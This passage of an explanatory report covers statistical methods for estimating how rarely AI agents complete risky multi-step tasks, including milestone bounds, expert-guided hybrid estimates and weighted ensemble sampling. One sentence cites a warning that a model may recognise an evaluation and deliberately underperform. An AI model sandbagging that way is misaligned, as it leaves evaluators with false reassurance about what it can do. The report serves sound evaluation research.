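Bpᵏ under full reset, and (Bp)ᵏ/k! under full retention,

provided that these values are small. Under full reset, the agent needs k successes in a row, and such a streak can begin at about B different points. Under full retention, the successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts, and there are about Bᵏ/k! ways to place them. The risk therefore grows much faster with the budget if the agent keeps its progress.

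The model applies to a deployed agent only under three conditions:

- **The agent follows the chain.** It cannot skip a milestone or take another route, and a failure erases exactly what the reset rule specifies.
- **Every attempt counts.** Each try uses one unit of the budget, although the agent may stop early.
- **The caps hold after every history.** Whatever has happened so far, including anything the agent remembers, its chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than the rate assumed for that milestone.

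These conditions allow an agent to adapt, use memory or receive help from a user, as long as none of this raises its chances above the caps. An agent that learns from its failures may well break the third condition.

The upper bound also assumes that success rates measured from prepared start states are at least as high as the agent's success rates from the states it reaches in use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and point out that the tests do not check it. Software engineers have a similar rule that each test case must be as likely to appear in testing as in real operation (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022). Prepared states can easily break the transport assumption, since an agent may find a human's half-finished work harder to continue than its own.

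### What forty failures cover

To get an upper confidence bound from the forty failures, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues considered every combination of milestone success rates that would produce no successes at least 2.5% of the time. If all four rates are equal, each can be as high as 1 − 0.025^(1/40), or 8.8%. Equal rates also give the largest product, 0.088⁴, so the upper bound on the chance of completing all four milestones in one run is about one in 16,600.

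This is lower than the credible bound of one in 2,700, but the difference does not show that Phuong and colleagues made a mistake. The two bounds measure different things, and the credible bound depends heavily on the prior.

The number of attempts an evaluator can allow depends on the reset rule. Suppose the evaluator wants to limit the risk of completion to 1%, at 97.5% confidence. Under full retention, the agent completes the task once four of its attempts have succeeded. If the success rate per attempt is 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. The record therefore supports a budget of at most ten attempts.

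Under full reset, the agent needs four successes in a row, and the last can come at any of B − 3 attempts, from the fourth to the final one. The risk is therefore at most (B − 3) × 0.088⁴, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. This slightly overstates the risk, because a new streak can only start after the previous one has failed. A computer-assisted search over the possible combinations of rates extended the limit to 185 attempts. Counted in complete runs, the limit is 166, which is similar because most runs at these rates fail on their first attempt.

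So the same forty failures cover either 185 attempts or ten, depending on what a failure erases. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also varied the record and the acceptable risk, using the simpler formula for full reset.

| Record and acceptable risk | Attempts covered, full reset | Attempts covered, full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 4 milestones, 10 failures each, 1% risk | 169 | 10 |
| 4 milestones, 20 failures each, 1% risk | 2,427 | 19 |
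| 4 milestones, 40 failures each, 1% risk | 37,061 | 37 |
| 4 milestones, 10 failures each, 0.1% risk | 19 | 6 |
| 3 milestones, 10 failures each, 1% risk | 8 | 4 |
| 6 milestones, 10 failures each, 1% risk | 222,455 | 31 |

Under full retention, doubling the number of failures roughly doubles the budget, so a large budget requires a very large record of failures. For a task with four milestones, limiting the risk over a million attempts to 0.01% requires about 1,200 failures under full reset and about 16 million under full retention.

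Evaluators should treat the last row of the table with caution. Going from four milestones to six adds only 20 failures to the record but multiplies the full-reset budget by about 1,300. Most of that increase comes from the assumption that each added milestone is a separate obstacle whose cap holds even after the agent has passed all the others.

The guarantee also requires the evaluator to fix the number of tests at each milestone in advance, and it covers only records with no successes. An evaluator who chooses the milestones or the stopping point after seeing some results needs a new calculation.

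### How a shared cause defeats the bound

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use an example to show why the caps must hold after every history. It has two milestones, full retention and a budget of two attempts. A hidden factor is set before each campaign (a series of attempts at the task) and is favourable with probability r. If it is favourable, every attempt in the campaign succeeds, and otherwise every attempt fails.

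Suppose r is 1%. An evaluator who tests each milestone in fresh campaigns finds a 1% pass rate on each. With those rates as caps, the model gives a risk of 0.01², or 0.01%. The true risk is 1%, because the agent passes both milestones whenever the factor is favourable.

The average success rate at the second milestone is 1% across fresh campaigns. But in deployment, the agent attempts that milestone only after passing the first, which happens only if the factor is favourable, so its chance of success is then 100%. A cap on the average does not limit this chance, because the average includes campaigns that would have ended earlier.

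The same kind of hidden factor would also invalidate the result for the forty failures. If the factor is favourable in 8.8% of campaigns, forty separate tests all fail with a probability of 2.5%, so the record is consistent with this case at the chosen confidence level. But the agent would have an 8.8% chance of completing all four milestones in its first four attempts. That is nearly nine times the accepted risk, even though a budget of four attempts is well within both limits.

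Reliability engineers have studied how to bound a system's failure rate when they can test only its components. Bishop and Povyakalo published a general method in 2020 for doing this from tests in which no component fails, and *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) builds on it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the method does not assume that failures are independent. Without that assumption, testing the components separately gives no better bound than testing the whole system if the system fails only when every component does.

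The same reasoning applies to an agent that must pass every milestone, with success in the place of failure. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, applied to the forty failures, gives ln(40)/40, or 9.2%, as the upper bound on the chance that a single run succeeds. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would give about the same bound. It is some 1,500 times higher than one in 16,600, entirely because of the conditions on deployment.

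A shared cause can also affect the tests themselves. Kaur warns that a model may recognise an evaluation and deliberately underperform. Forty failures could then all result from one decision, and they would be weak evidence of how the agent behaves in use.

### Why expert counts do not meet the conditions

An evaluator cannot apply this guarantee to an ordinary hybrid estimate, because the guarantee requires a record without successes. A guided run continues only if the expert finds a useful continuation, so nearly every step has at least one success. Other formulas can turn counts that include successes into a confidence bound on the product of the steps' success rates. But that bound would apply to a deployed agent only under similar conditions, which the hybrid does not meet.

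The steps of a guided run are the messages that the agent happened to write, so the evaluator cannot fix them in advance. Another successful run may have different or fewer steps, and the agent can also recover from a continuation that the expert rejected. Both possibilities violate the condition that the agent follows a single chain.

The hybrid also lacks a realistic reset rule. It multiplies one step rate per message, as if the agent had a single attempt at each step and any failure ended the run. An agent that writes a useless message usually keeps its earlier work and tries again, which is closer to full retention. In the earlier example of a task that takes six useful messages, each with a 30% chance, the hybrid gives a solve rate of 0.07%. If a useless message only uses up one of the agent's 30 allowed messages, the solve rate is 92%.

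Even without recoveries, the measured step rates would not be upper bounds. They come from a few histories that an expert steered, and the agent may do better after a history the expert never saw. They could be upper bounds only if the expert always picked the branch with the highest step rates, and experts cannot reliably tell which branch that is.

The count at each step also depends on the expert's judgement, whereas the milestone tests record whether the agent passed. A strict expert who rejects useful continuations reports a rate below the agent's true rate. The evaluator may then treat that rate as an upper bound even though the agent already exceeds it.

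## Checking the assumptions and repairing the estimate

An evaluator can test most of the hybrid's assumptions with a second expert and some extra agent runs. The checks below start with the cheapest, and all use the example of a 20-step task on which the expert credits eight in ten continuations at each step, giving a hybrid estimate of 1.2%. The evaluator should set the largest acceptable error for the decision in advance, say a factor of three, because people are tempted to accept a larger one once they have seen the results.

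### Checks that need no new agent runs

Comparing the existing guided runs requires no new runs. When the evaluator counts ten continuations per step, the natural logarithm of each run's estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.71. With three runs, the largest estimate should therefore be less than about ten times the smallest in 95% of experiments. If the gap is wider, the runs probably differ in some lasting way, such as one having used a faulty server or followed a bad branch, and the evaluator should not rely on an average of three. A narrower gap is only weak evidence against such a difference, because a cause that affects one run in ten is absent from all three runs 73% of the time.

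Next, a second expert should judge the same continuations blind. The evaluator shuffles each set of ten, hides the first expert's count and pick, and shows the next step only after the second expert has recorded a count. The evaluator then calculates a solve rate from each expert's counts.

Suppose the first expert credited 160 of the 200 continuations in a run. The second credits 170, adding 14 that the first rejected and rejecting four that the first credited. They agree on 91% of continuations (κ = 0.69), but if the differences are spread evenly over the steps, their judgements give solve rates of 1.2% and 3.9%. If the experts were equally lenient, a split as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur only about 3% of the time. The solve rates differ by more than the tolerated factor of three, so the evaluator should stop using the estimate until the experts have recounted with a clearer definition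 of progress. If the rates are close, the experts may still share a mistake, which only agent runs can reveal.

### Resuming runs from rejected continuations

To measure recovery, the evaluator resumes the agent from continuations that the expert rejected, lets it finish without help, and grades the outcome. The evaluator also needs runs from credited continuations at the same steps, because the recovery rate r is the ratio of the two success rates. Late steps are the most informative, since few runs from early steps solve the task. Each run should start from a different continuation so the result does not depend on a handful of them.

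In three guided runs of the example task, steps 11 to 20 contain about 60 rejected continuations. The evaluator resumes the agent once from each of these and once from each of 60 randomly chosen credited continuations. This takes about as much computation as 30 complete runs. If the agent solves the task in 8 of the 60 runs from rejected continuations and in 32 of the 60 from credited ones, r is 0.25, with a 95% range of 0.13 to 0.50.

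With these values, the recovery formula shows that the hybrid estimate is too low by a factor of 3.4 (range 1.9 to 10). The corrected solve rate is 3.9% (range 2.1% to 12%), before allowing for uncertainty in the step rates. The evaluator should stop using the uncorrected estimate unless the whole range for the factor is below the tolerated error. A range that low is achievable with this sample size, since the factor could have been at most about 1.7 if none of the 60 runs had recovered.

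The check is better at showing that an estimate is wrong than at correcting it. The correction is much less reliable on longer tasks. With the same step rate and range for r, the hybrid estimate for a 60-step task could be too low by a factor of anywhere from 6 to 1,100. Early mistakes may also be harder or easier to undo than the late ones in the sample.

### Following a random branch

To measure how much the expert's picks raise the estimate, the evaluator makes a second set of guided runs. The expert counts the credited continuations as before, but the agent follows one of them chosen at random. These runs give the right solve rate on average if rejected continuations never succeed.

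The evaluator compares the average logarithm of the estimates in the two sets. Counting noise alone can make the sets differ by a factor of up to about 3.1 with three runs of each kind, or about 1.9 with ten of each. Large differences between branches add more noise, and a few very poor branches can exaggerate the gap by pulling down the average logarithm. If the gap exceeds both the noise and the tolerated error, the evaluator should discard the best-branch estimates and report the random-branch ones.

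Testing single steps would take less of the expert's time, but it would miss small effects that compound over many steps. If the expert's pick is 5% more likely to lead to success than a random credited continuation, 60 runs resumed from each will almost never show the difference. Over 20 steps, that advantage raises the estimate by a factor of 2.7.

### Comparing with easier versions of the task

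The most demanding check tests all the assumptions together. The evaluator makes several easier versions of the task, for example by adding a hint, allowing more messages or removing some steps, until the agent solves them between 10% and 50% of the time. For each version, the evaluator does 100 complete unaided runs and a new set of guided runs, then divides the hybrid estimate by the end-to-end estimate. The evaluator should stop using the hybrid if this ratio is outside the tolerated range for any version, or if it moves steadily away from 1 as the versions get harder.

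A method that estimates solve rates well on easy versions of a task may not do so when success is rare. Suppose r is 0.25 throughout. On a version with a step rate of 0.95, the hybrid gives 36% and the true rate is 47%, a gap of about two standard errors with 100 runs. At a step rate of 0.5, the hybrid is too low by a factor of 87. Multiplying the hard version's estimate by 1.3, the correction factor from the easy version, would leave nearly all of this error. Making a task easier can also remove the step that makes success rare.

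### Weighted ensemble sampling

The main repair is to let the expert decide how to allocate the runs, but to calculate the probabilities from what the agent does. Weighted ensemble sampling, which Højmark and colleagues recommended, does this. The method comes from protein simulations, and *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) adapted it to text generation.

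Applied to an agent, the method works as follows:

1. The evaluator starts N copies of the run, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Every copy continues to the next checkpoint without help. Its weight does not change.
3. The expert sorts the copies into groups by how promising they look.
4. The evaluator decides how many copies each group should have next, keeping the total at N and giving every occupied group at least one. New copies come from random draws within the group, with replacement, in proportion to weight. They share the group's total weight equally.
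5. The evaluator repeats steps 2 to 4 until the runs end, then adds up the weights of the copies that solved the task.

Promising copies increase in number and each carries less weight, while unpromising copies decrease in number and each carries more. A group's total weight changes only when copies move into or out of it as they continue.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the copies are grouped. Let V again be the agent's chance of solving the task from a given point, and let S be the sum of each copy's weight times its V. At the start, every copy's V is the solve rate and the weights add up to 1, so S is the solve rate. When a copy continues without help, its V may rise or fall but stays the same on average. When the evaluator redraws a group of total weight W as n copies, each new copy has weight W/n and, on average, the group's weighted average V. The n copies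 therefore contribute as much to S, on average, as the group did before. At the end, V is 1 for a solved run and 0 for a failed one, so S is the estimate, and its average is still the solve rate.

The result of this calculation does not depend on the expert's groups or the number of copies in each. The evaluator can even change the grouping rule during the experiment, as long as each decision uses only what has happened so far.

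Suppose that ten continuations each have a weight of 0.1, and the expert marks two as promising. The promising group has a total weight of 0.2 and the other group 0.8. The evaluator gives each group five copies, with weights of 0.04 and 0.16. If runs from the two groups succeed with probabilities 0.3 and 0.01, the estimate centres on

5 × 0.04 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.16 × 0.01 = 0.068.

Writing off the other eight continuations, as the hybrid does, gives 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06.

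The advantage is much larger when the expert is wrong. Suppose the expert marks two of the poor continuations instead of the two good ones. The marked pair succeeds with probability 0.01, and the other eight average 0.0825. The weighted estimate still centres on 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.0825, or 0.068, while the hybrid gives 0.002.

Poor grouping instead makes the estimate less precise. Compared with running each of the ten continuations once, the correct grouping lowers the variance by about 40% and the mistaken one roughly doubles it. According to Liu and colleagues, a group's ideal share of copies is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of the results within it. In the correct grouping, this gives 5.4 copies to the promising group and 4.6 to the other, so five each is nearly ideal.

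Adding groups can increase the variance. If the evaluator splits one group into parts of 90% and 10% without separating good copies from bad, and gives both parts the same number of copies, the variance from that checkpoint rises by 64%.

### The experiments on text generation

Liu and colleagues first estimated how often a small language model, trained on children's stories, continued a harmless opening with a highly toxic story. This happened 13 times in about a million direct samples, a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. They then ran weighted ensemble sampling dozens of times, with 14,336 samples at a time. The gain in the table is the number of direct samples needed for the same precision, divided by the number the method used. The row for direct sampling is calculated from the reference rate.

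| How the partial stories were grouped | Mean estimate (per 100,000) | Standard deviation | Estimates of zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No groups (direct sampling) | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% | 1 |
| At random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91% | 0.18 |
| By toxicity so far | 1.86 | 4.79 | 6% | 0.38 |
| By the model's internal activations, then by toxicity | 1.29 | 2.00 | 3% | 2.16 |

Grouping by toxicity alone did worse than direct sampling, because a story's opening words may not show what will follow. The same could happen if an expert grouped an agent's runs by how much visible work the agent had done rather than how likely each run was to succeed. The last row shows the best of several versions. Another version, which used the model's activations, gained nothing (1.01).

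Even in the best version, the standard deviation is about one and a half times the estimate, so a single experiment can be far off even though the method is unbiased. The reference rate is also uncertain, since 13 events are consistent with any rate from about 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. The means are therefore too noisy to rank the methods by how close they come to the reference rate.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to dangerous requests, using 1,024 samples per estimate and five repetitions. For a request about illegal goods, the reference rate was 0.25% and the estimates had a spread of 0.07 percentage points, about half the spread direct sampling would give. For two requests with rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, direct sampling would have been at least as precise.

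The weighted samples also remain valid if the definition of success changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, the true rate rose from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. The old samples, regrouped using only the new threshold, gave an estimate of 28.5. An evaluator could likewise score the same ensemble of agent runs by both ordered grading and outcome grading.

### What agents would also need

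A partial story is easy to copy because it is only text, but copying an agent's run requires its transcript, files, running programs, memory, network connections and the number of messages it has left. The 2026 version of splitting in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, a related method applied to communication networks, also has to save the simulator's full state at each level.

Software for copying running environments is improving quickly. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies a whole running environment without administrator rights. Copies share memory until one of them changes it. For an agent that operates a chip-design program, this reduced the time per copy from 86.5 seconds to 1.03. *Planarian* (2026) takes snapshots between an agent's tool calls and can do so while the model is writing its next message, so the snapshots add less delay.

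Effects outside the environment are harder to copy. *DeltaBox* (2026) can return an agent's sandbox to an earlier state, but it cannot undo a change to a remote database. If ten copies of a run log in to the same online account, one copy's actions can change another's chances of success, and the proof no longer applies. The evaluator would have to replace such services with simulated ones that can be copied.

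Sorting the copies also takes work: with 100 copies and ten checkpoints, an expert would have to assess up to 1,000 partial runs. A language model could do most of the sorting, because mistakes in it don't bias the estimate, though this would be risky in the hybrid. Copies with a common ancestor have correlated results, so the evaluator should repeat the whole procedure several times and base the uncertainty range on how much the estimates differ between repetitions.

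### Other rare-event methods

Importance sampling is another way to get the probabilities right, because a modified model assigns a known probability to everything it writes, while the exact probability of an expert's pick is unknown. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) push a model's internal activations towards harmful answers, sample from the modified model and reweight the results. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and about 500 samples for probabilities near one in 10,000. But when Liu and colleagues ran this method on their toxic-story task, its estimates varied more than those from direct sampling would have, so the gain depends heavily on the task.

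*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains the altered model by adjusting its weights. For the paper's most easily verified events, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, the average gain was more than 800-fold after accounting for training. With 128 samples per estimate on a small model, the 95th-percentile error for events this rare was still about a factor of 16.

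Both methods need access to the model's internals, and both become unstable on long runs because a run's weight is a product over all its tokens. Suppose the altered model's probability for each token is typically 5% too high or too low, and the errors are independent. After 100 tokens, the weights typically vary by a factor of 1.6. Højmark and colleagues' experiments allowed an agent up to 30 messages of 1,024 tokens each. An agent that used them all would write about 30,000 tokens, and the weights would then typically vary by a factor of about 6,000, so a few runs would dominate the estimate. Weighted ensemble sampling avoids this because it never alters the agent.

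Dorman and colleagues instead cut a finished text at a random point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version based on a score. The score must rise gradually as the text gets closer to the rare event. When Yang and colleagues tested the method on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it found none. Applying the method to an agent would also require restoring the environment to its state at any point in the run.

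*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that needs no access to a model's internals, but it estimates how often severe behaviour occurs across many prompts rather than across repeated runs of one task.

### When to buy more end-to-end runs

For solve rates of a few per cent, complete runs are usually the better choice. If the true rate in the recovery example is 3.9%, 100 complete runs will produce about four successes, which gives a 95% range of 1.1% to 9.9%. This range is about as informative as the corrected hybrid estimate, and complete runs require no assumptions about recovery, branches or experts.

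Whether the hybrid is a better use of money than complete runs depends on the price of the expert's time and the price of a run. Suppose an expert judges ten continuations at each of the 30 messages in three guided runs, and each judgement takes a minute. The 900 judgements take 15 hours, which costs $1,500 at $100 an hour. If a complete run costs $2, the same money buys 750 runs, enough for seven or eight successes at a solve rate of 1%. At a solve rate of one in 10,000, those runs would very likely all fail, and an indirect method becomes worth its risks. If a run costs $50, the money buys only 30 runs, and the hybrid is competitive at much higher solve rates.

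Weighted ensemble sampling is worthwhile only if it increases precision by a larger factor than it increases the compute per run. The best gain on the toxic stories was a factor of 2.16, so there would be almost no benefit if copying and sorting doubled the compute. The gain could be much larger on a task where progress is gradual and easy to recognise. In the earlier example, dividing a task into four equal milestones reduced the variance by a factor of about 27, and an ensemble could approach this if its groups matched the milestones and it made few copies of hopeless runs.

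If success depends on one nearly impossible step, there is no partial progress to group by. The evaluator should instead save the state just before that step in several of the agent's own runs and spend most of the budget on direct attempts from there.
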